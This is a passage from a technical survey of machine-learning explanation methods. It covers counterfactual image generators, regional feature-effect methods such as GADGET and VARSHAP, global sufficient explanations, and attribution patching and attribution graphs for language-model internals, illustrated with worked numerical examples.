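A generator may also make the opposite error and leave out something the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) tested this with StylEx, which includes the classifier in the generator's training. StylEx gives the generator the intended classifier output and penalises it if the classifier's output for a reconstructed image differs from that for the original. A search then changes each number in the generator's code separately and keeps the ones that most affect the classifier across many images.

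Changing up to ten of these numbers reversed the prediction for every retinal photograph in the test. When the generator was trained without the classifier, the same procedure reversed none, because the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas. For photographs of leaves, training with the classifier raised the share of predictions reversed from 58% to 91%. For perceived age in faces, it made hardly any difference (93% and 94%), presumably because a generator has to learn about wrinkles and glasses anyway to draw convincing faces. Training the generator without the classifier is therefore most dangerous when the classifier relies on fine details, as classifiers often do in medicine.

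StylEx also changes one attribute at a time. If the generator stored the printed mark and the lesion in different numbers, changing the mark alone would show that the classifier ignores it. In a user study, people who had seen two examples of an attribute recognised it in a new image 92% to 98% of the time.

Some researchers deliberately leave the classifier out. In *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) argue that a classifier may need only part of a lesion to make its decision, while a doctor wants to see all of it. Their generator turns a diseased scan into a healthy one without using a classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) swaps codes between two classes without a classifier, so that a classifier's biases can't affect the images. These are reasonable ways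 to study a disease, but the resulting maps can't show whether a particular classifier has a fault.

A method can also hide a classifier's faults by design. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalises changes to features that are correlated with the class but don't cause it, while acknowledging that the classifier may rely on them. In the paper's traffic sign example, the explanation should change what the sign displays but not its shape. This gives more sensible advice about signs, but an engineer would want to know if the classifier relies on the shape.

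### One opaque model explaining another

Even a generator that fits the data perfectly can give a misleading explanation. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that generators can produce the same range of images and still give different counterfactuals for a particular image.

Class association embedding is open to this problem too. Suppose half the scans in each class have a light background and half have a dark one, so the background is unrelated to the disease. A good generator stores the background in the individual code and keeps it the same when swapping the class code. Another generator could store a 0 in the individual code for "light if healthy, dark if diseased" and a 1 for the reverse, so swapping the class code would also change the background.

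The second generator satisfies every penalty in the training table. It reproduces the original image, encoding a new image returns the codes that went into it, and swapping back restores the original background. The new images look real and belong to the right class, because each background is equally common in both classes. Yet the saliency map would mark the background of every scan. A real network may learn the sensible arrangement more easily, but the penalties don't guarantee that it will.

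Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. This makes it hard to tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier, the generator's model of realistic images, or an accident of the search.

The best reply is that users can check the generator's output without understanding the generator. If the classifier changes its prediction for the new image, that is a fact about the classifier, however the image was made. The user can also undo one change at a time and rerun the classifier, which would expose both the printed mark and the changing background. But this can't reveal features that the generator failed to change.

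Researchers can also test the generator directly. He and Gori checked whether class information had leaked into the code for shared features by training a simple classifier on that code alone. With two equally large classes, the classifier would be 50% accurate if the code contained no class information. Their method came close, at 58% for brain tumours and 54% for two retinal diseases, while three earlier methods scored between 61% and 76%. This would be a useful test for class association embedding, whose individual code is large enough to hide a lesion.

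An explanation's faithfulness score can't replace such tests. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains predictions about time series, found that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness without being a better model of the data. The generator's uncertainty estimates were least accurate on the kinds of data where its explanations scored as most faithful.

Kelly and colleagues explain why a classifier calls a scan healthy without using a generator. Their method finds the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased. It looks up the smallest set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the diseased prediction, then moves pixel values in a small region of the healthy scan towards the values in that set. If the prediction doesn't change, it tries a larger region.

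On 560 brain scans, this succeeded 85% of the time within a fairly small perceptual distance of the original, more often than a generative adversarial network or a diffusion model. The adversarial network's outputs were far more alike than the original scans were, which suggests that it had learned a single way to make any scan look diseased. On skin lesions, however, both the adversarial network and the diffusion model succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed.

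This comparison favours methods that make small changes, and a small change to a few pixel values may be an adversarial example. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, and an auditor should know if a medically meaningless change produces a diagnosis. The method also uses artificial inputs, since it finds the important pixels by covering the others, usually with zeros.

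Another option is to build the classifier and the generator as one model, as in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024). The explanation then uses the same latent code as the prediction, so the two can't rely on different features. But this approach can't explain an existing network.

### Other ways to share what the dataset shows

Class association embedding uses the dataset twice, first to build a code space and then to choose a route through it. Other methods do only one of these, so comparing them with class association embedding helps show where the benefit comes from.

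Diffeomorphic counterfactuals, which Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2023, take the code space from the dataset but still follow the gradient. They use an invertible network $g$ that turns a code $z$ into an image $x = g(z)$. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$, a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient in code space changes the image by about

$$\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla f(x).$$

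Suppose the data vary a lot in $x_1$ and hardly at all in $x_2$, so that $x_1 = 10z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.1z_2$. If the classifier's gradient is $(1, 50)$, an ordinary search changes almost only $x_2$, which would soon produce an image unlike the data. The search in code space moves the image in the direction $(100, 0.5)$, which is almost entirely along $x_1$.

This discourages unrealistic changes but doesn't remove local traps. Where the classifier's gradient is zero, the formula also gives zero, so the search still gets stuck on a plateau. Some code spaces also allow adversarial changes. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that a gradient search in an autoencoder's code space produced only imperceptible changes, and that adding a diffusion model made them meaningful.

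Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, look for one direction in code space that works for every image. They make many small random changes to the code of a single image, record how the classifier responds, and train a small network to predict the response. The gradient of that network gives the direction. For any other image, the program only has to find how far to move its code in that direction.

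One such direction changed the predicted class of 96% to 98% of face photographs, depending on the dataset and the class. On chest X-rays, the figure ranged from 75% for lung lesions to 91% for lung opacity. These results complicate the case for planning a route from the whole dataset, because Sobieski and Biecek found the direction from the surroundings of a single image, much as a gradient method would. Working in the code space may avoid most traps, and planning the route may add less.

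Even a direction that changes the prediction for nearly every image may not be the right explanation. When Sobieski and Biecek repeated the search from five different photographs, the resulting directions changed the predicted age about equally often but altered the skin, eyes and chin in visibly different ways. Each direction shows one way to change the prediction, and a user who saw only one could easily mistake it for the classifier's rule.

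Later methods therefore look for several directions. *DifCluE* (2025) divides each class into clusters and finds a direction for each cluster, since a class may contain several types of image. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) object that a single direction mixes features that tend to occur together. A direction for blond hair, for example, may also change a person's apparent gender.

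DiDAE starts from a large image model trained for general use and a dictionary of directions in its code space. It moves an image's code along one direction at a time, decodes the result and checks whether the real classifier changes its prediction. It doesn't use gradients, which makes it up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods.

Bender and colleagues demonstrated DiDAE on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. The dictionary had 6,144 directions, and the most active one on these photographs represented trains, so it didn't help explain how the classifier tells the two apart. Ranking the directions by how often they changed the prediction revealed two irrelevant clues, rail tracks and graffiti. The direction for tracks changed the prediction in 40 confirmed cases. The edited images showed that its automatic label was too broad, because the classifier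 responded to a view straight down a receding track rather than to rails in general. Correcting this fault raised the average accuracy across photographs with and without such a view from 96.4% to 97.2%.

DiDAE checks each direction in its dictionary separately on the real classifier, which handles the printed mark better than a single class code can. But if the dictionary has no direction for something the classifier relies on, such as the mark, DiDAE can't find it. The demonstration was also a fairly easy case, because the classifier was a single linear layer on top of another general-purpose image model.

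## Explaining regions of the input space, and whether global information helps

Suppose a model has two features, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}x_1 & x_2>0\\ -x_1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model's slope for $x_1$ is 1 when $x_2$ is positive and −1 otherwise. On average over the data, $x_1$ has no effect, because the two halves cancel out. The gradient at $(0.5, 0.3)$ is $(1, 0)$, which is correct nearby but does not show that the slope for $x_1$ changes once $x_2$ falls to 0. A regional explanation divides the input space into regions and describes the model separately in each. Here, splitting the inputs at $x_2 = 0$ and giving one slope for each side describes the model exactly.

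### How GADGET finds the regions

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose a method called GADGET that searches for such regions. For each input in the data, it varies one feature, keeps the others fixed and records the output as a curve. It then subtracts each curve's own average, so that only the feature's effect remains. If the feature doesn't interact with any other, all the curves are identical. GADGET measures how much they differ within a region $A$ by

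$$R_j(A)=\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in A}\bigl(h_{j}^{(i)}(t_k)-\bar h_{j}(t_k)\bigr)^2,$$

where $h_j^{(i)}(t_k)$ is the height of input $i$'s curve when feature $j$ has the value $t_k$, and $\bar h_j(t_k)$ is the average height in the region.

In an example with four inputs, $x_2$ equals −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and $x_1$ varies over −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The curves are straight lines with slopes −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the total variation is 10. Splitting off either the lowest or the highest value of $x_2$ reduces the total to 6.7, while splitting between −0.2 and 0.3 reduces it to 0. GADGET tries every candidate split, keeps the best one, and repeats the search inside each new region until further splits barely reduce the variation or the regions contain too few inputs.

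An earlier method, REPID, does this for one feature at a time, so each feature gets its own regions. GADGET can find one set of regions for several features. It also works with Shapley values and with accumulated local effects, which average the model's slopes only over realistic inputs.

Curves can also differ by accident, because a flexible model may learn interactions from noise. Herbinger and colleagues add a check for this called PINT. It shuffles the answers in the training data, retrains the model and measures again how much each feature's curves vary, typically repeating the whole process 100 or 200 times. A feature passes if its curves vary more in the original model than in 95% of the retrained ones. When the data contained no effects, about 5% of features passed, as intended. But PINT isn't a formal statistical test, and it can be wrong when features depend strongly on each other.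 It also needs the training data and a way to retrain the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

### What the experiments found

Herbinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 noisy examples of a rule much like the one above, in which the slope of $x_1$ changes from −3 to 3 when $x_3$ passes 0. GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$, which removed 98.6% of the variation in the effect of $x_1$.

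Correlated features made the search less reliable. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET chose the right feature for its first split in only 70% of 30 runs using the curves described above. Those curves include combinations of values that rarely occur in the data, where the network's output is unpredictable. When GADGET used accumulated local effects instead, it chose the right feature in every run.

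On real data, dividing people into regions revealed differences that were not visible in the averages. One model predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, would rate a defendant as high risk. On average, ethnicity and gender changed the prediction only slightly. GADGET divided the 3,373 defendants into four groups by age and number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger among people over 32 with more prior crimes and among younger people with few prior crimes. This is evidence about the model that Herbinger and colleagues trained on COMPAS ratings, not about COMPAS itself.

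For a spam filter with 57 features, two rounds of screening left 12 to examine, but splitting the input space into five regions removed only 67% of the variation. GADGET works best when an effect changes abruptly. If the model is $x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which changes gradually. Splitting the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal parts leaves $1/k^2$ of the variation, so it takes ten regions to remove 99%. A region's average slope may also differ from the slope at the input being explained.

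A follow-up, *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), looks for regions where different explanation methods agree. It proves that if two methods fill in absent features in the same way, only interactions can make their scores differ. In models of bicycle rentals, splitting the input space into up to eight regions removed 96% to 97% of the disagreement between individual curves and their average. Users training a new model can also build the regions into it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives each feature a few curves and uses the other features to choose among them. On 24 datasets, these models never did worse than a baseline with one curve per feature.

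### Building a global account from local explanations

Other methods combine many local explanations. MAPLE, introduced in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), uses a random forest to decide which training examples count as neighbours of an input. Near $x_2 = 0$ in the opening example, an ordinary neighbourhood would mix the two slopes. A neighbourhood that stops at the boundary gives the right slope, but the slope alone doesn't show that the boundary exists. MAPLE therefore also uses its neighbourhoods to detect global patterns such as this boundary.

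*Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes how GLocalX merges similar local explanations step by step. In an early test of this approach, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 while approximating the model about as well. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, found that as few as five local models can approximate the original model on many problems. Two local models and a rule for choosing between them would be enough for the opening example.

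For images, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) summarises a network by prototypes, each representing a typical strategy for reaching a prediction. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) explains that the method first scores how much each pattern the network detects internally contributed to each prediction. The method then clusters predictions with similar scores and takes the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new prediction far from its nearest prototype counts as an outlier, which gives the user a reason to check it.

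In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) turn local explanations into rules about named parts. For each photograph, they search for minimal sets of regions that keep at least 90% of the classifier's score when the rest is blurred. They match the regions to parts such as "head" or "wing" and choose a short list of part combinations that covers most of the photographs. The matching was 84% accurate on average, so some rules may name the wrong part.

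All these methods repeat any faults in the explanations they start from. If LIME marks a suppressor variable as important in every image, merging its explanations will make that look like a general rule.

### Too much global information or too little?

Xie and colleagues blame local traps on too little global information, because a method that uses only information near the input can't detect where the class changes. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) argue that SHAP has almost the opposite problem, because its scores depend too much on data far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem had already stated this problem precisely.

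The opening example illustrates their objection. At $(0.5, 0.3)$, the interventional Shapley values are $(0.25, 0.25)$. If the model instead output $x_1$ everywhere, its behaviour around this input would stay the same, but the Shapley values would become $(0.5, 0)$.

VARSHAP keeps the Shapley formula but replaces $v(S)$ with the variance of the output under small random changes:

$$V(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon_S)\bigr].$$

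Here $\varepsilon_S$ is bell-shaped noise, centred on zero, that changes every feature except those in $S$. Fixing an important feature reduces the variance a lot, so its score is a large negative number. For a linear model, the score is minus the squared weight times the variance of the noise. An applicant therefore can't tell from a VARSHAP score whether a feature helped or hurt.

Gajewski and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients in three groups. They changed the formula for one group and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of another. SHAP's score for the second feature changed from positive to negative, while the VARSHAP and LIME scores stayed about the same. A Shapley value compares a patient with the whole population, so it should change when predictions for part of the population change. Gajewski and colleagues call this a flaw in SHAP, but it is one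 only if the user wanted to know what the model does near this patient.

They also compared eight versions of VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME on three datasets, using measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. VARSHAP had the best average rank, 3.39, against 3.74 for the better version of SHAP and 5.51 for the best version of LIME. Its lead came mainly from stability and simplicity. The better version of SHAP ranked first on all three standard faithfulness measures, and LIME ranked first when those measures used black as the replacement value. These results don't show that staying close to the input makes an explanation more faithful.

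### Two different questions

Suppose the model in the opening example predicts one class when its output is positive and another when it isn't. From $(0.5, 0.3)$, the shortest way to change the class is to lower $x_2$ to 0, a distance of 0.3. A search that follows the gradient changes only $x_1$, which it has to lower by 0.5. This supports Xie and colleagues, because the gradient doesn't point along the shortest route. But Gajewski and colleagues are also right that only $x_1$ affects the output very close to the input.

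If the model is edited to output $x_1$ everywhere, lowering $x_2$ no longer changes the class, and the nearest class change comes from lowering $x_1$ to 0. No single list of scores can explain both nearby behaviour and where the class changes, because the first explanation should stay the same after this edit and the second has to change.

VARSHAP's own scores depend on which points count as nearby. The table gives their sizes for the original model at $(0.5, 0.3)$, assuming the formula also holds outside the range of the data.

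| Standard deviation of the noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With narrow noise, $x_2$ almost never crosses 0, so it seems irrelevant. With noise of 0.3, it crosses often enough to rank first, and at 1 the wide variation in $x_1$ outweighs it again. PatternLocal's scores similarly depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Like SmoothGrad, VARSHAP misses saturated features when the noise is narrow.

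The two papers also use global information differently. SHAP uses the dataset as the baseline for its scores, so changing the data changes what a score means. Class association embedding uses the dataset to decide where to search, which is less risky because the user can still check the result on the model itself.

A regional explanation can answer both questions when the regions are simple. For the input $(0.5, 0.3)$, it gives a slope of 1 for $x_1$ and shows that this slope holds only while $x_2$ stays above 0. It is less useful against traps in small parts of the input space, since Herbinger and colleagues note that GADGET works well only if the interactions aren't too local.

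### Why a global explanation can be easier to compute

Global explanations can also have a computational advantage. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a looser kind of sufficient explanation, which has to keep the predicted class only with some chosen probability. The local version fixes the explanation's features at one input's values and draws the others from a distribution. The global version averages the probability of keeping the class over all inputs.

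The XOR alarm from earlier sounds when exactly one of two sensors is on. Suppose each sensor is independently on 10% of the time. The table gives the probability that the alarm's state stays the same when we fix some sensors and redraw the rest.

| Sensors fixed | Input with both sensors on | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 70% |
| One | 10% | 82% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Suppose we want a probability of at least 80%. A simple algorithm starts with both sensors fixed and drops one at a time while the target still holds. For the single input, dropping either sensor lowers the probability to 10%, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns both, even though the target also holds with neither sensor fixed. In the global version, it drops one sensor and correctly stops there.

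Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature never lowers the global probability, so this algorithm always finds a set from which no feature can be removed. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, whereas the local problem is NP-hard. For a single decision tree, the global problem is also easy when the features are independent, but the local problem remains hard.

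Finding the smallest possible set is harder than finding one that can't shrink further. With a fixed dataset and independent features, another simple algorithm finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The local version has no such guarantee unless P = NP, even for a dataset of one example.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a fixed dataset covers a tiny part of a large input space, so an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions. Their algorithm instead covers every combination of feature values, assuming the features are independent and each takes only a few values. With high probability, it finds a set of at most $k$ features whose average reliability is close to the best possible. The running time grows rapidly with $k$, but only polynomially with the total number of features.

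They compared it with a simpler method that adds the most helpful feature at each step, using small neural networks trained on nine datasets. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the simpler method. Even the simpler method's worst result was only 1.8 percentage points less reliable than the best set, so the practical difference was small. For $k = 5$, their algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes on the five datasets they report in detail, while the simpler method took a fraction of a second. But the simpler method failed badly on artificial XOR-like rules, where no feature helps until all the others are present.

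These results don't make local explanations easy to compute, because the global sets contain different information. If the opening model predicts a class from the sign of its output, both features are needed globally. But this doesn't tell someone whose input is $(0.5, 0.3)$ that the shortest way to change the prediction is to lower $x_2$.

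## Attribution inside language models

Attribution methods can score a network's internal parts as well as its input features. Researchers mostly do this with language models, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and score every possible next token. A language model's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a similar list for each available token, called a key. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head copies from each token. Layers of ordinary neurons sit between the attention layers.

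### Patching one internal value

Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value on another prompt and records how the output changes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". If giving one neuron its Beijing value makes the model less likely to answer "Spain", that neuron contributed to the answer. The effect of a part $n$ is

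$$I(n) = L\bigl(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\bigr) - L(x),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the other prompt, $n(x')$ is the part's value on the other prompt, and $L$ is some measure of the output, such as the score for "Spain".

Activation patching is occlusion inside the network, with a run on a second prompt as the baseline. The replacement is at least a value that the network produces, although it may never occur alongside the other values. Like occlusion, activation patching needs a separate run for every part tested. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to test.

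Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying the change in each value by the gradient:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \bigl(n(x') - n(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}(x).$$

Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts. But it uses the slope at a single point, so saturation can make its estimates inaccurate.

Suppose an attention head gives "Barcelona" a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how well the token's key matches the query, and the score for "Spain" is five times this weight. On the original prompt $s = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997. With the key from the other prompt $s = -2$, and the weight is 0.119. Activation patching gives the true effect of changing the key:

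$$5 \times (0.119 - 0.9997) \approx -4.40.$$

The slope of the weight at $s = 8$ is only 0.000335, so attribution patching gives

$$5 \times 0.000335 \times (-2 - 8) \approx -0.017.$$

The estimate is about 260 times too small. The gradient can also overestimate an effect. If $s$ rose from 0 to 10, the estimate would be 12.5 and the true effect 2.5. Overestimates do less harm, because researchers usually check the highest-ranked parts with activation patching, which would reveal the error. They rarely check parts whose estimates are close to zero, so underestimates can go unnoticed.

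### Two repairs for missed effects

Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with true effects in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and found that the estimates missed many effects of queries and keys. Their fix recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct answer of −4.40. Applying it to all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra runs of the model.

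Effects can also cancel out. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly but lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 11%, putting it at 4.99, the total estimate is only 0.01. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the neuron's own layer, which gives 0.46. This is so close to 0.5 partly by luck, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

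Most of the improvement on attention parts came from the first repair. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and it helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. The evidence that GradDrop works by correcting cancellation is mixed. Of the three neurons whose ranks it corrected most, two had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as cancellation between direct and indirect effects would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

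Neither repair guarantees that attribution patching finds every important part. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the lower-ranked parts to estimate an upper limit on any effect they have missed. They tested these methods on only a few sets of prompts, because measuring the true effects takes so much computation.

### From single parts to circuits

Attribution patching can also score the connections between a model's parts. Researchers use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model still common in experiments, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and neuron layers.

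Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested circuits by replacing every connection outside them with its value from another prompt. They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the whole model's performance on the original prompts, and $b'$ is its performance on the altered prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

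To correct for saturation, they use integrated gradients, averaging the gradient at five points on a line between the two prompts. Text has no halfway point, so they blend the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. If $s$ changed in equal steps across these points in the earlier example, the estimate would be −3.75, much closer to the true −4.40.

The size of the improvement depended on the task. In one task, GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". Circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they included 1,000 connections, partly because the method had missed a connection from the input to the first neuron layer, which the repaired method found. When the model had to name a capital's country, the repaired method's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. But in a task about which of two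 people received an object, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on true activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

Activation patching isn't a perfect standard either. When the model had to name an object's category, one version of the repaired method found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, but activation patching did not. Like occlusion under the OR rule, activation patching can give both of two connections a score of zero when either one alone is enough to produce the output.

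*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which edits facts stored in language models, uses the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching because the plain version often gives "broken" circuits that lack important intermediate parts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that both versions need a second prompt that lines up with the first. Such a prompt is easy to write for Barcelona and Beijing, but much harder for an ordinary conversation.

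### Attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its score can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features, learned patterns that are each active on few tokens and often correspond to something a person can name. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the language model's neuron layers. When the transcoder replaced those layers in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half the cases.

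To explain a single prompt, they add error terms that make the copy match the original model exactly on that prompt. They also hold the attention weights fixed, along with the divisors that the model uses to normalise its internal values. The only operations left between one internal feature and the next are multiplication and addition, so the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

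where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. The contributions add up exactly to the total input of $t$. An attribution graph draws them as arrows from the prompt to the output. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters.

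Holding attention fixed avoids the saturated softmax but leaves out whatever determined the attention weights. In the Barcelona example, the graph would treat the weight of 0.9997 as a constant. It would show the information copied from "Barcelona" but attribute nothing to the match between key and query, which was worth 4.40. Ameisen and colleagues show a similar failure on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". They report many cases in which this makes their graphs "essentially useless". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a way of tracing circuits that is meant to explain why each head attends where it does.

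An attribution graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that make it decline to answer, and other features suppress them when it recognises a name. A graph of a confident answer would not show the suppressed features unless a researcher already suspected they mattered and added them.

Even where attention matters little, the graph describes the copy only near one prompt, much as a gradient describes a model near one input. Ameisen and colleagues compared the copy with the original model by changing internal features in both. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The researchers therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. According to Neuronpedia,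 a website that hosts attribution graphs, several groups have rebuilt the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings.

### Weights that hold across prompts

Explaining how a model works in general would require weights between its internal features that hold for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculated such weights, but many of the largest ones connected features with no apparent relation.

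Models represent more features than they have dimensions to store them in, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose a model stores three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A later part that reads the first feature with a weight of 1 also reads each of the other two with a weight of −½, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. Olah, Turner and Conerly (*A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights and say that avoiding them was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt most features are inactive, so their connections contribute nothing.

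Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove the interference by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

This made many more of the strongest connections interpretable. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero even though it is real and important. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helped. Among features active on two-digit addition, most connections made sense, such as one from a feature for "6 + 9" to a feature for answers ending in 5.

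*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured the problem in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, internal features and outputs gave about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only make predictions worse.

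They then removed the weights with the least effect on the model's output. Removing 70% of them raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3 at the end of training. However, almost half of the weights in a random sample improved predictions on average. Removing every weight that didn't help would therefore still leave far more than a person could read, even though the model is thousands of times smaller than Pythia-12B. Turner and colleagues suspect that different internal features would give a simpler description, but nobody has found such features for this model.

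### Scores for one sentence and average scores

An alternative is to score internal features on many examples and average the results. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such averages with scores for single sentences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal values into features, to get 32,768 features from a middle layer of GPT-2 small. They then trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

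SHAP gave each feature a score for the classifier's prediction. To check the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one feature at a time to zero inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and these changes, averaged over 100 sentences. The importance correlation compares only their sizes, while the direction correlation also takes their signs into account.

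| Comparison | Linear, per sentence | Linear, averaged | Network, per sentence | Network, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, all features tested | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Importance, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all features tested | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When only active features are compared, scores for single sentences rank importance no better than average scores for the linear classifier, and worse for the network. They seem much better when inactive features are included, because many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. For direction, the scores for single sentences are still better when only active features are compared, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging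 destroys information about direction.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. The scores for single sentences predict direction only slightly, with correlations of about 0.1. Most of the gap comes from the averaged scores, which tend to predict the wrong direction. Reversing their signs would give correlations of 0.31 and 0.44, higher than those for single sentences, so averaging hasn't removed all the information. The scores also explain the classifiers, but the experiment tests them on GPT-2, so a score could be correct for a classifier and still fail if GPT-2 uses the feature differently.

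Agreement between methods was again a poor guide to a feature's actual effect. For the network classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. In a separate test that increased each feature instead of removing it, the rankings correlated with the size of the effect on GPT-2 at only 0.20 to 0.28.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP distinguished the affected features from others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

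### How laboratories use these methods in late 2026

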